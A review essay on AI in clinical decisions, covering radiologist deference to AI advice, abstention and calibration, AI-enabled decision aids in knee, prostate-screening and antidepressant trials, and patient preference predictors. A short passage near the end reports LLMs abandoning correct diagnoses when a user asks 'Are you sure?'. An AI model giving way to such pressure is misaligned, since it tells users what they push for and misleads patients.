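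Instead of a single verdict, an AI system can also give a list of possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, found that such lists increased the risk that radiologists would follow a wrong suggestion, even though doctors already reason this way and the format seems less likely to close off their thinking. Step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and more appropriate reliance on the model, perhaps because a radiologist can find the step where an argument fails, while several plausible diagnoses may only make a list look thorough.

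This result also complicates the case against explanations, because a chain of reasoning is a kind of explanation. A list that gives strong evidence against each option might still help, but developers would have to test it separately.

*Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) argues for building AI around the way doctors think, instead of training it to imitate and improve on their decisions. It suggests that AI support mental simulation, in which a doctor imagines how a plan might turn out. For example, software could ask her what she would expect to see tomorrow if her diagnosis were wrong. The paper says such methods reduce overconfidence and improve reasoning, but it only proposes AI tools and does not test one.

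### Leaving uncertain cases to the clinician

Software could also abstain from answering when it is likely to be wrong. Everett and colleagues describe work by Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), who studied where pathologists did well and badly at finding breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The researchers then trained a model to be most accurate where the pathologists were weakest, and to learn when to hand a case to a pathologist.

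Abstaining helps only if the clinician does better than the software on the cases it hands over. Suppose the stronger AI in the earlier example answers 80 of the 100 cases and gets 78 right. It leaves the other 20 to the clinician, though it would have got 12 of them right. If she gets 14 right, the total is 92, two more than the AI would have got alone. If she gets only 10, the total falls to 88. She might well do worse than the AI, because blurred scans are difficult for clinicians as well as for software.

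When the software hands a case to the clinician without showing its answer, she can't be misled by wrong advice or helped by right advice. In effect, her RSR is 100% and her RAIR is zero for these cases. The software could reduce the loss of right advice by showing its answer, clearly marked as uncertain, after she has recorded hers.

The software also needs a reliable estimate of when it is likely to be wrong. Everett and colleagues hope for AI systems with well-calibrated confidence, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Without good calibration, the software would hand over easy cases and answer difficult ones wrongly.

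Even with good calibration, the cases the AI keeps may get less attention. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports how this kind of sorting can change radiologists' routines. The software marked some scans as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist and could present these scans one after another for faster reading. Some radiologists read all the "normal" scans in the AI software, then switched to another program for the rest, partly because it made doubtful scans easier to discuss with colleagues. The AI's label therefore affected how they read a scan before they opened it, and they read many of the more difficult scans without AI support.

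In the example above, the software is still wrong on two of the 80 cases it keeps. A doctor would have to review all 80 carefully to find them, which would remove most of the time saved. If she won't do that, the hospital should treat those 80 answers as the software's decisions and judge whether its error rate is acceptable.

### What training can and cannot do

Training is the easiest remedy for institutions to introduce because it requires no change to the software, but there is little evidence that it prevents deference. In the first Pakistani trial, wrong advice lowered participants' scores despite their training. Hayden and colleagues gave their medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, and some still became less accurate after consulting the chatbot. Neither study had an untrained group for comparison. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated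 Primary Care Consultations* cites research suggesting that LLMs help physicians more when combined with AI-literacy training or a collaborative workflow.

Medical experience may protect clinicians better than lessons about AI. Orson Xu's team also gave the skin-diagnosis task to 320 medical students, and Columbia DBMI reports that the students deferred to wrong advice more than the experienced physicians did. Xu explains that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas novices may treat it as part of the evidence. If so, hospitals should be most careful about giving AI advice to trainees, who also have the most to gain from it.

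Courses might work better if they taught the weaknesses of a particular tool. A radiologist who knows that her software often misses fractures near the edge of the image has a reason to look there, while from a general lecture on automation bias she would learn only to be careful everywhere. Researchers could test such a course by assigning some clinicians to take it and others not to, then comparing how the two groups respond to both right and wrong advice from that tool. The test needs both kinds of advice because a course that only taught clinicians to reject the tool's advice more often would still improve their responses to wrong advice.

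Training is unlikely to enable individual doctors to notice that a system has deteriorated. At the end of Schlicker's experiment, only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, although its accuracy had fallen from 90% to zero within 40 recordings. In practice, the change would usually be smaller. If a system's error rate doubled from 5% to 10%, a doctor who saw 20 outputs a week would see one extra error a week, and might not recognise it. A hospital that processed 2,000 a week would have 100 extra errors, which would show up clearly if it compared a sample of outputs with confirmed diagnoses. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to share this monitoring, because they can see patterns across patients that a doctor under time pressure can't.

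## Which designs keep the choice with the patient?

A hospital that monitors its software well can give doctors a more reliable estimate of a patient's risk, but a doctor can still make a decision based on that estimate without consulting the patient. To prevent this, a design has to help patients understand their options, say what matters to them and influence the decision. Few studies have tested whether AI tools do this.

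### A large literature with few trials

Giorgetti and colleagues read 399 full papers for their review and kept only those that discussed what AI means for shared decision-making. They report 66 included studies in the abstract and 78 in the results, but fewer than one in ten was experimental by either count. They excluded 70 studies of AI that predicts scores and 30 of AI that educates patients because these papers mentioned shared decisions without examining how the software would affect them. Evidently, many researchers present prediction models as aids to shared decisions without checking whether they help with those decisions.

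*Leveraging artificial intelligence for collaborative care planning* (Di Palma, Scendoni and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 publications and also described the systems as in early development. *Systematic review to understand users perspectives on AI-enabled decision aids* (Hassan, Slight and colleagues, 2024) covered 26 articles on what people think of these tools. Patients found them easy to understand, while clinicians worried about outdated information and about treating too much or too little. Both could be right, because a patient can understand a tool without being able to tell that its advice is out of date.

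### Two trials in patients with worn knees

The best-known trials concern knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint wears down and becomes painful and stiff. A patient can have the joint replaced or rely on exercise, weight loss, painkillers and injections. Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, randomly assigned 145 patients with advanced disease at a clinic in Austin, Texas, and analysed results from 129.

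Every patient received an education module that explained the condition and compared the treatments. Patients in the AI group also rated how much pain relief they wanted, how ready they were to commit to recovery, and how much surgical risk they would accept. A machine-learning model then estimated their chances of benefit and complications from a knee replacement. The patient and the surgeon received a report before the consultation, and the surgeon went through it with the patient.

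The same team ran a larger trial of the tool, reported in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025). A "digital twin" is a computer model of an individual patient. In this trial, it produced a personal report on the likely results of surgery.

| Outcome | 2021: AI aid | 2021: education only | 2025: AI aid | 2025: education only |
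|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 69 | 60 | 101 | 100 |
| Decision quality (0–100) | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Patients who gave less than full marks for involvement | 12% | 47% | 32% | 41% |
| Knee health at last follow-up (0–100) | 50.7 | 42.8 | 69.5 | 47.0 |
| Length of consultation (minutes) | 27.1 | 24.9 | 24.0 | 22.5 |
| Patients who had a knee replacement | 23% | 12% | 25% | 15% |

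In the first trial, the AI group did significantly better on decision quality, involvement and satisfaction with the consultation. Its knee scores also improved by 4.9 points more (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 9.0). In the second trial, the AI group again reported better decision quality, as well as less uncertainty about the decision and, after six to nine months, less regret. But the difference in involvement was not significant. The tool did not significantly lengthen consultations in either trial.

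Neither trial shows how much the AI contributed. The control patients received neither the preference questions nor the predictions, so asking patients how much pain relief they want and how much risk they would accept might have produced much of the benefit by itself. Di Palma and colleagues recommend comparing AI tools with a well-designed decision aid that has no AI, as well as with usual care.

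The surgeons also knew which patients had the full tool and may have spoken to them differently. Kevin Bozic, one of the two surgeons in the larger trial, had helped to develop the tool. He and Jayakumar report no personal financial interest in it, but their university has a royalty agreement with the company behind it. Both trials took place at one specialised clinic that offers physiotherapy, behavioural therapy and dietary advice alongside surgery, so a busy surgical centre might get different results.

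The gain in knee health in the larger trial is surprisingly big. About ten more patients in every 100 had surgery in the AI group than in the control group. Even if surgery raised each of those patients' scores by 50 points, the group's average would rise by only five points, but the difference between the groups was 22. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that patients who used the full tool were more engaged and followed their treatment plans better. This might explain some of the difference. However, they also cite another team's trials of an online aid that gave individual predictions for knee replacement. It improved decision quality, mainly by increasing patients' knowledge, but had no clear effect on regret, satisfaction or quality of life.

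In both trials, patients with the AI tool had more knee replacements, though neither difference was statistically significant. Across the two trials combined, 41 of 170 patients with the tool had the operation, compared with 22 of 160 without it, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce. The tool may have helped patients who stood to benefit from surgery to recognise this. But its model predicted only the results of surgery, so patients saw a personal forecast for one option and general information about the others. A patient who reads that surgery has a 75% chance of helping would need the same kind of figure for physiotherapy to compare the two fairly.

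### What the scales measure

Researchers can assess a patient's part in a decision by observing the consultation, asking the patient about it, or comparing the outcome with what the patient wanted, but each method misses different things.

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Observer scale, such as OPTION | Trained raters score a recorded consultation for how far the clinician involved the patient | Whether the patient understood the options |
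| CollaboRATE | The patient rates the effort made to explain the health issue, listen to what matters most, and include it in the next steps | Improvement, when most patients already give full marks |
| Decision process score | The patient reports whether the clinician offered a choice, discussed the pros and cons of each option and asked for a preference | Options that the clinician never mentioned |
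| Decisional Conflict Scale | The patient reports how informed, supported and certain they feel, and how clear about their values | Certainty that comes from being steered |
| Value-congruence | Researchers compare the treatment chosen with what the patient said mattered | Influence of the tool on what the patient says matters |

Both knee trials used CollaboRATE to rate patients' involvement and the decision process score to rate decision quality. In the larger trial, the tool improved decision quality ratings but not involvement ratings, so the conclusion depends on which scale is used. Jayakumar and colleagues think the decision process score may be more direct, because it asks about the particular options for a bad knee. Another possible reason for the difference is that 59% of the control patients gave full marks on CollaboRATE, which left little room for improvement.

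Patients' decisional conflict can fall substantially without a decision aid. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, which tested an aid without AI, patients' average conflict score fell from 57 to 10 after ordinary counselling and from 43 to 9 after counselling with the aid. After adjustment, the aid made no difference to patients' scores. *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction* describes two earlier trials in which web-based aids improved patients' knowledge and preparedness but didn't reduce conflict compared with good standard care.

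A low conflict score is not always a good sign, either. The surgeon in Rapid City offered only mastectomies, so a patient might have felt no conflict because she didn't know she had a choice.

### A recommendation that pleased patients

A trial in Taiwan shows why satisfaction is a poor substitute for participation. It concerned prostate-specific antigen (PSA) screening, a blood test that can find dangerous prostate cancers early but also finds cancers that would never have caused harm. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Web-Based Personalized Machine Learning Recommendations to Enhance Shared Decision-Making*, studied 367 men aged 50 or over who had never had the test. All watched a video, talked to trained staff and rated what mattered to them.

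Half the men then saw one more screen, which began "Your most likely choice is" and advised them either to accept screening immediately or to reconsider or refuse it. Staff described this as a second opinion based on the choices of similar patients. The model was trained on the answers and choices of 507 earlier patients. Unlike the knee trials, this one isolated the effect of the AI's output, because the control group went through every other step.

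The men who saw the recommendation reported less decisional conflict, averaging 31.6 compared with 35.4 on a scale where 64 is the most conflicted. They were also far more satisfied with their decision. They said they were less worried, though total anxiety scores did not differ.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the recommendations strongly influenced what the men chose. Of those advised to accept screening, 51% accepted it, compared with 24% of the control group. But the model gave that advice to men whose answers already suggested they would accept, so more of them would probably have done so anyway. A fairer comparison includes everyone. Of the 185 men who saw a recommendation, 55 (30%) accepted screening, compared with 44 (24%) of the 182 who saw none. Chance could easily explain that difference. Since the control group answered the same questions, the researchers could run the model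 on those answers and compare the men who received each recommendation with the control men who would have received it.

The prediction was also barely more accurate than assuming that every man would decline. It matched the final choice of 131 of the 185 men (71%), while that assumption would have matched 130. The men nevertheless felt better informed and more confident that they had chosen well. Questionnaires about satisfaction or decisional conflict can therefore produce good scores even when the advice is hardly better than a blanket guess.

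Greater accuracy would not solve this problem, because even a perfect model of what similar men choose would reproduce their misunderstandings along with their values. If most of the 507 men did not understand that screening can find harmless cancers, the model would predict the choices of men who don't know this.

### Asking, adjusting or predicting

Software can collect preferences from the patient, change its recommendation to fit them, or predict them from data. The knee tool collected them, as did the app in *Patient preferences as human factors for health data recommender systems*, which let orthopaedic patients tell their clinicians what they wanted from treatment. Patients found the app simple and said that its five kinds of outcome covered their main priorities.

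Asking patients about their preferences lets them give unexpected answers, but the questions still reflect a developer's assumptions. In the knee tool, each preference question had a scale with surgery at one end and non-surgical treatment at the other. Wanting lasting pain relief therefore moved a patient's answer towards surgery, although whether surgery would give that patient lasting relief is a question of fact. A better design would first record the wish for pain relief and then show how well each treatment is likely to meet it.

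PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool for choosing an antidepressant, goes further and changes its recommendation to fit the answers. Its developers used data from 130 randomised trials and the health records of more than 25 million patients in England, according to *Extending the Impact of Mood Disorder Care Through Treatment Optimization and Accessibility*. Patients rank the "deal-breaker" side effects they most want to avoid. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* explains that the tool combines these preferences, and the clinician's, with its predictions to produce a personal ranking of drugs for patient and clinician to discuss. This is close to the value-flexible design that McDougall wanted from Watson. A patient who most wants to avoid weight gain and one who most wants to avoid insomnia can get different lists, even if the drugs would work equally well for both.

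*A decision support system to personalize antidepressant treatment* reports a trial of 540 adults with depression at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK, half of whom used the tool. The main outcome was whether they stopped treatment within eight weeks for any reason. Pye (2026), in *AI tool cuts antidepressant drop-out rates by 40%, trial finds*, reports that patients whose drug was chosen with the tool were 40% less likely to stop. The benefit to patients depends on how many would have stopped without the tool. If 30 in 100 stop under usual care, a 40% reduction keeps 12 more on their drug; if 10 in 100 stop, it keeps four more.

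The University of Oxford (2026), which developed PETRUSHKA, calls this the first demonstration that a clinical prediction tool in mental health is effective. The result is encouraging because people often stop taking antidepressants due to side effects. A drug that avoids the ones a patient fears should be easier to keep taking. But the trial was not double-blind, and by 24 weeks fewer than half of the participants supplied anxiety scores. As in the knee trials, comparison with usual care can't separate the effect of the predictions from that of asking patients what they want. Staying on a drug also doesn't show that the patient helped to choose it.

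A ranking has to change enough to reflect the patient's preferences. PETRUSHKA applies an explicit algorithm to a patient's ranked side effects, whereas the LLMs in Basu's tests changed their advice only slightly in response to preferences.

The Taiwanese screening tool asked men to rate what mattered to them, then used those ratings to predict their choice. Other systems try to infer preferences from health records, surveys or online behaviour without asking the patient. Di Palma and colleagues summarise a 2025 scoping review of 67 studies on AI that measures or predicts patients' values. Technical performance was promising, but most applications were theoretical or proofs of concept, and few researchers had tested them on outside data. Many of the tools predicted preferences to help clinicians or services, and few helped patients work out what they wanted.

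Di Palma and colleagues argue that when a patient can speak, a predicted preference should prompt a question and not settle the decision. A doctor might say, "Many people in your position would rather avoid an operation. Is that true for you?" This could help a patient who doesn't know where to start, though it could also discourage one who wants something unusual. Asking what the patient wants before revealing the prediction would reduce that risk.

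### When the patient cannot speak

The case for predicting a patient's preferences is strongest when nobody can ask the patient. If someone is unconscious or has advanced dementia, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative, who tries to say what the patient would have wanted. Surrogates find this difficult, may agonise over it and may still be wrong. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, they predict patients' preferences no better than chance. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* makes the narrower claim that the decisions of estranged family, friends and court-appointed surrogates are often no better than chance.

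In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical "patient preference predictor". *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey many people about their age, education, religion, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in imagined situations. A model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably choose.

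Suppose an AI model estimates that 70% of people like a certain unconscious patient would refuse a ventilator. If doctors always follow the majority, 30 of every 100 such patients will get the opposite of what they would have chosen. Relatives might make more mistakes on average, but a daughter may know that her father is one of the 30. Wrongly withholding a ventilator is also very different from wrongly using one, because a patient who dies without a ventilator can't be given one later.

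Critics object that predicting a patient's preferences from other people's answers uses the wrong kind of evidence, because even an accurate guess does not reflect the patient's own reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, try to meet this objection by proposing an LLM adapted to each patient's own data, such as earlier treatment decisions. They argue that its predictions could be more accurate for the individual and closer to the patient's own values.

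This answers part of the objection, because a man's own words about his brother's death on a ventilator are much better evidence than his postcode. But the Ethics Committee of the Italian intensive care society, which Di Palma and colleagues cite, warns that digital traces and recorded conversations do not automatically count as an expressed wish. People joke, exaggerate and write for a particular audience. The predictions might also be worst for people who rarely go online, because the model would have less of their writing to learn from.

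Patients' preferences also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their minds about end-of-life care in ways nobody could have predicted. This problem affects relatives' judgments and written instructions as well as software, so it is not a reason to reject prediction altogether. The paper concludes that a prediction should be only one component of the decision.

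The hardest problem may be testing such a model. Researchers can ask healthy people what they would want and check whether the model predicts their answers, but they can't ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction was right. Using the model earlier can reduce this uncertainty. A woman with early dementia could read its predictions, correct them and put the corrected version in an advance directive, so that her doctors would later have a statement she had approved.

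### Five questions for a consultation

For patients who can speak, as most can, Di Palma and colleagues turn their account of the three-way encounter into five requirements an observer could check.

| Domain | Question | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Role and influence | Can the patient say what the AI contributed and whether it changed the proposal? | Explains the tool's function, its effect on the proposal and the limitation that matters most here |
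| Verification and contestability | Has someone checked the output independently, and can others challenge it? | Checks the inputs, intended use and evidence, and looks for findings that do not fit |
| Preferences | Did the patient's stated priorities alter the discussion? | Asks which outcomes matter, which burdens are least acceptable and what practical limits the patient has |
| Uncertainty and revisability | Did uncertainty lead to a practical next step? | Defines the outcome and time period, and agrees when to reconsider |
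| Accountability and continuity | Can someone later reconstruct the decision and the AI's part in it? | Uses authorised software, keeps a proportionate record and reports unsafe behaviour |

The fourth domain is the least familiar. Doctors often tell patients that an estimate is uncertain without saying what anyone will do about it. In interviews about a model that predicts postpartum depression, patients, health professionals and developers wanted to know what action should follow a prediction of high risk and who would respond. Di Palma and colleagues therefore ask for a named person or service, and for either a date or a change in the patient's condition that would trigger a review.

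The paper acknowledges that its framework has had little testing. The framework draws on 21 sources selected for relevance, one author did all the coding, and the paper calls the result a "testable proposition", not a validated standard. It proposes asking patients, clinicians and developers to judge the five domains, then piloting them in one clinic. Researchers could only then test whether patients understand more and get treatment that fits their priorities when their clinicians follow the framework more closely.

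Peter, the patient who dislikes tablets, can serve as a test case. His doctor first explains his 12% ten-year risk and says that a calculator worked it out from his health record. She tells him that the program suggests a statin to everyone above 10%, but that nobody has yet asked him what he thinks of that.

She explains that she measured his blood pressure again because the recorded figure looked high, and that the estimate stayed at 12%. The formula leaves out his father's heart attack at 52, so his true risk may be somewhat higher, though she can't say exactly how much.

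Then she sets out the options. Peter could start a statin, try one for three months, concentrate on giving up smoking first, or leave things as they are and check again later. If a statin prevents a quarter of these heart attacks and strokes, the doctor would say that 9 in 100 people like him would have a heart attack or stroke with the tablet, compared with 12 without it. She would also say that 91 would avoid one with the tablet and 88 without it, because people can react differently to the two versions.

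When the doctor asks what matters most to him, Peter says that he lays floors for a living and couldn't work with aching muscles. He would rather stop smoking and see what difference it makes. The doctor tells him she thinks a three-month trial of the statin would also be reasonable, but he prefers to wait. She refers him to a stop-smoking service and books him a follow-up with her in six months. They agree to talk sooner if he changes his mind or his blood pressure rises, and she tells him to call an ambulance if he has chest pain.

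Before he leaves, she asks him to explain the plan in his own words. If he says, "The computer decided I don't need the tablet," she needs to return to the decision with him. In her note she records the estimate, the repeated blood pressure, the missing family history, his worry about work and the date of the next appointment. Ruth, whose estimate was also 12%, might have left with a prescription after an equally good conversation.

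This conversation would fill much of a short appointment, and nobody has tested whether doctors could manage it routinely. Staff could also tick off the five questions without talking to the patient. Di Palma and colleagues warn that documentation alone doesn't show that patients participated meaningfully, and suggest also observing consultations and interviewing patients.

### When the patient brings a chatbot's advice

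Some patients consult an AI system before they see the doctor. A chatbot can translate a scan report into plain language and help a patient prepare questions. It can also invent sources, overlook a patient's other illnesses, or present a population average as confident personal advice.

How well people can use a chatbot may matter more than how accurate it is on its own. Bean and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Working alone, the LLMs identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models identified one in fewer than 35%, which was no better than people who looked for information in their own way. Newer models may do better than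 those in the study, which included GPT-4o, but a patient who leaves out an important symptom can still get an answer that fits their description but not their actual condition.

Patients also have few ways to check an answer, and asking the chatbot whether it is sure may not help. In a 2026 test of ten LLMs that Di Palma and colleagues describe, asking "Are you sure?" without adding new information made diagnoses less accurate overall, because the models abandoned more right answers than wrong ones. A patient who keeps pressing may end up with the answer he hoped for or feared.

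How this affects consultations is mostly unknown. Hack and colleagues suggested in 2026 that better-prepared patients might prompt doctors to explain their decisions more fully, an effect they call "soft accountability". Di Palma and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis, and that a fluent but wrong answer could instead lead to conflict. A patient who has consulted a chatbot may arrive thinking the decision is already made, and the doctor then has to reopen it.

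Di Palma and colleagues advise treating the chatbot's answer as part of the patient's history. The doctor asks what the patient typed, what the full answer was, and whether the patient has already acted on it, for instance by stopping a medicine. She then asks what the patient found convincing or worrying. She can keep what is correct, point out the specific mistake and explain how the correction changes the options. This is more useful than dismissing the whole answer, which might teach the patient not to mention the chatbot next time.

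A patient's deference to a chatbot is harder to notice than a doctor's because it can look like a preference. Suppose a woman with early breast cancer asks for a mastectomy after a chatbot recommended one. A surgeon who agrees immediately may think she is respecting the woman's wishes, when both are following the software. If the surgeon asks why, the woman might say that a mastectomy would help her live longer, a mistake the surgeon can correct. Or she might say she couldn't bear months of worrying that the cancer would return in the same breast, in which case a mastectomy may well be right for her.
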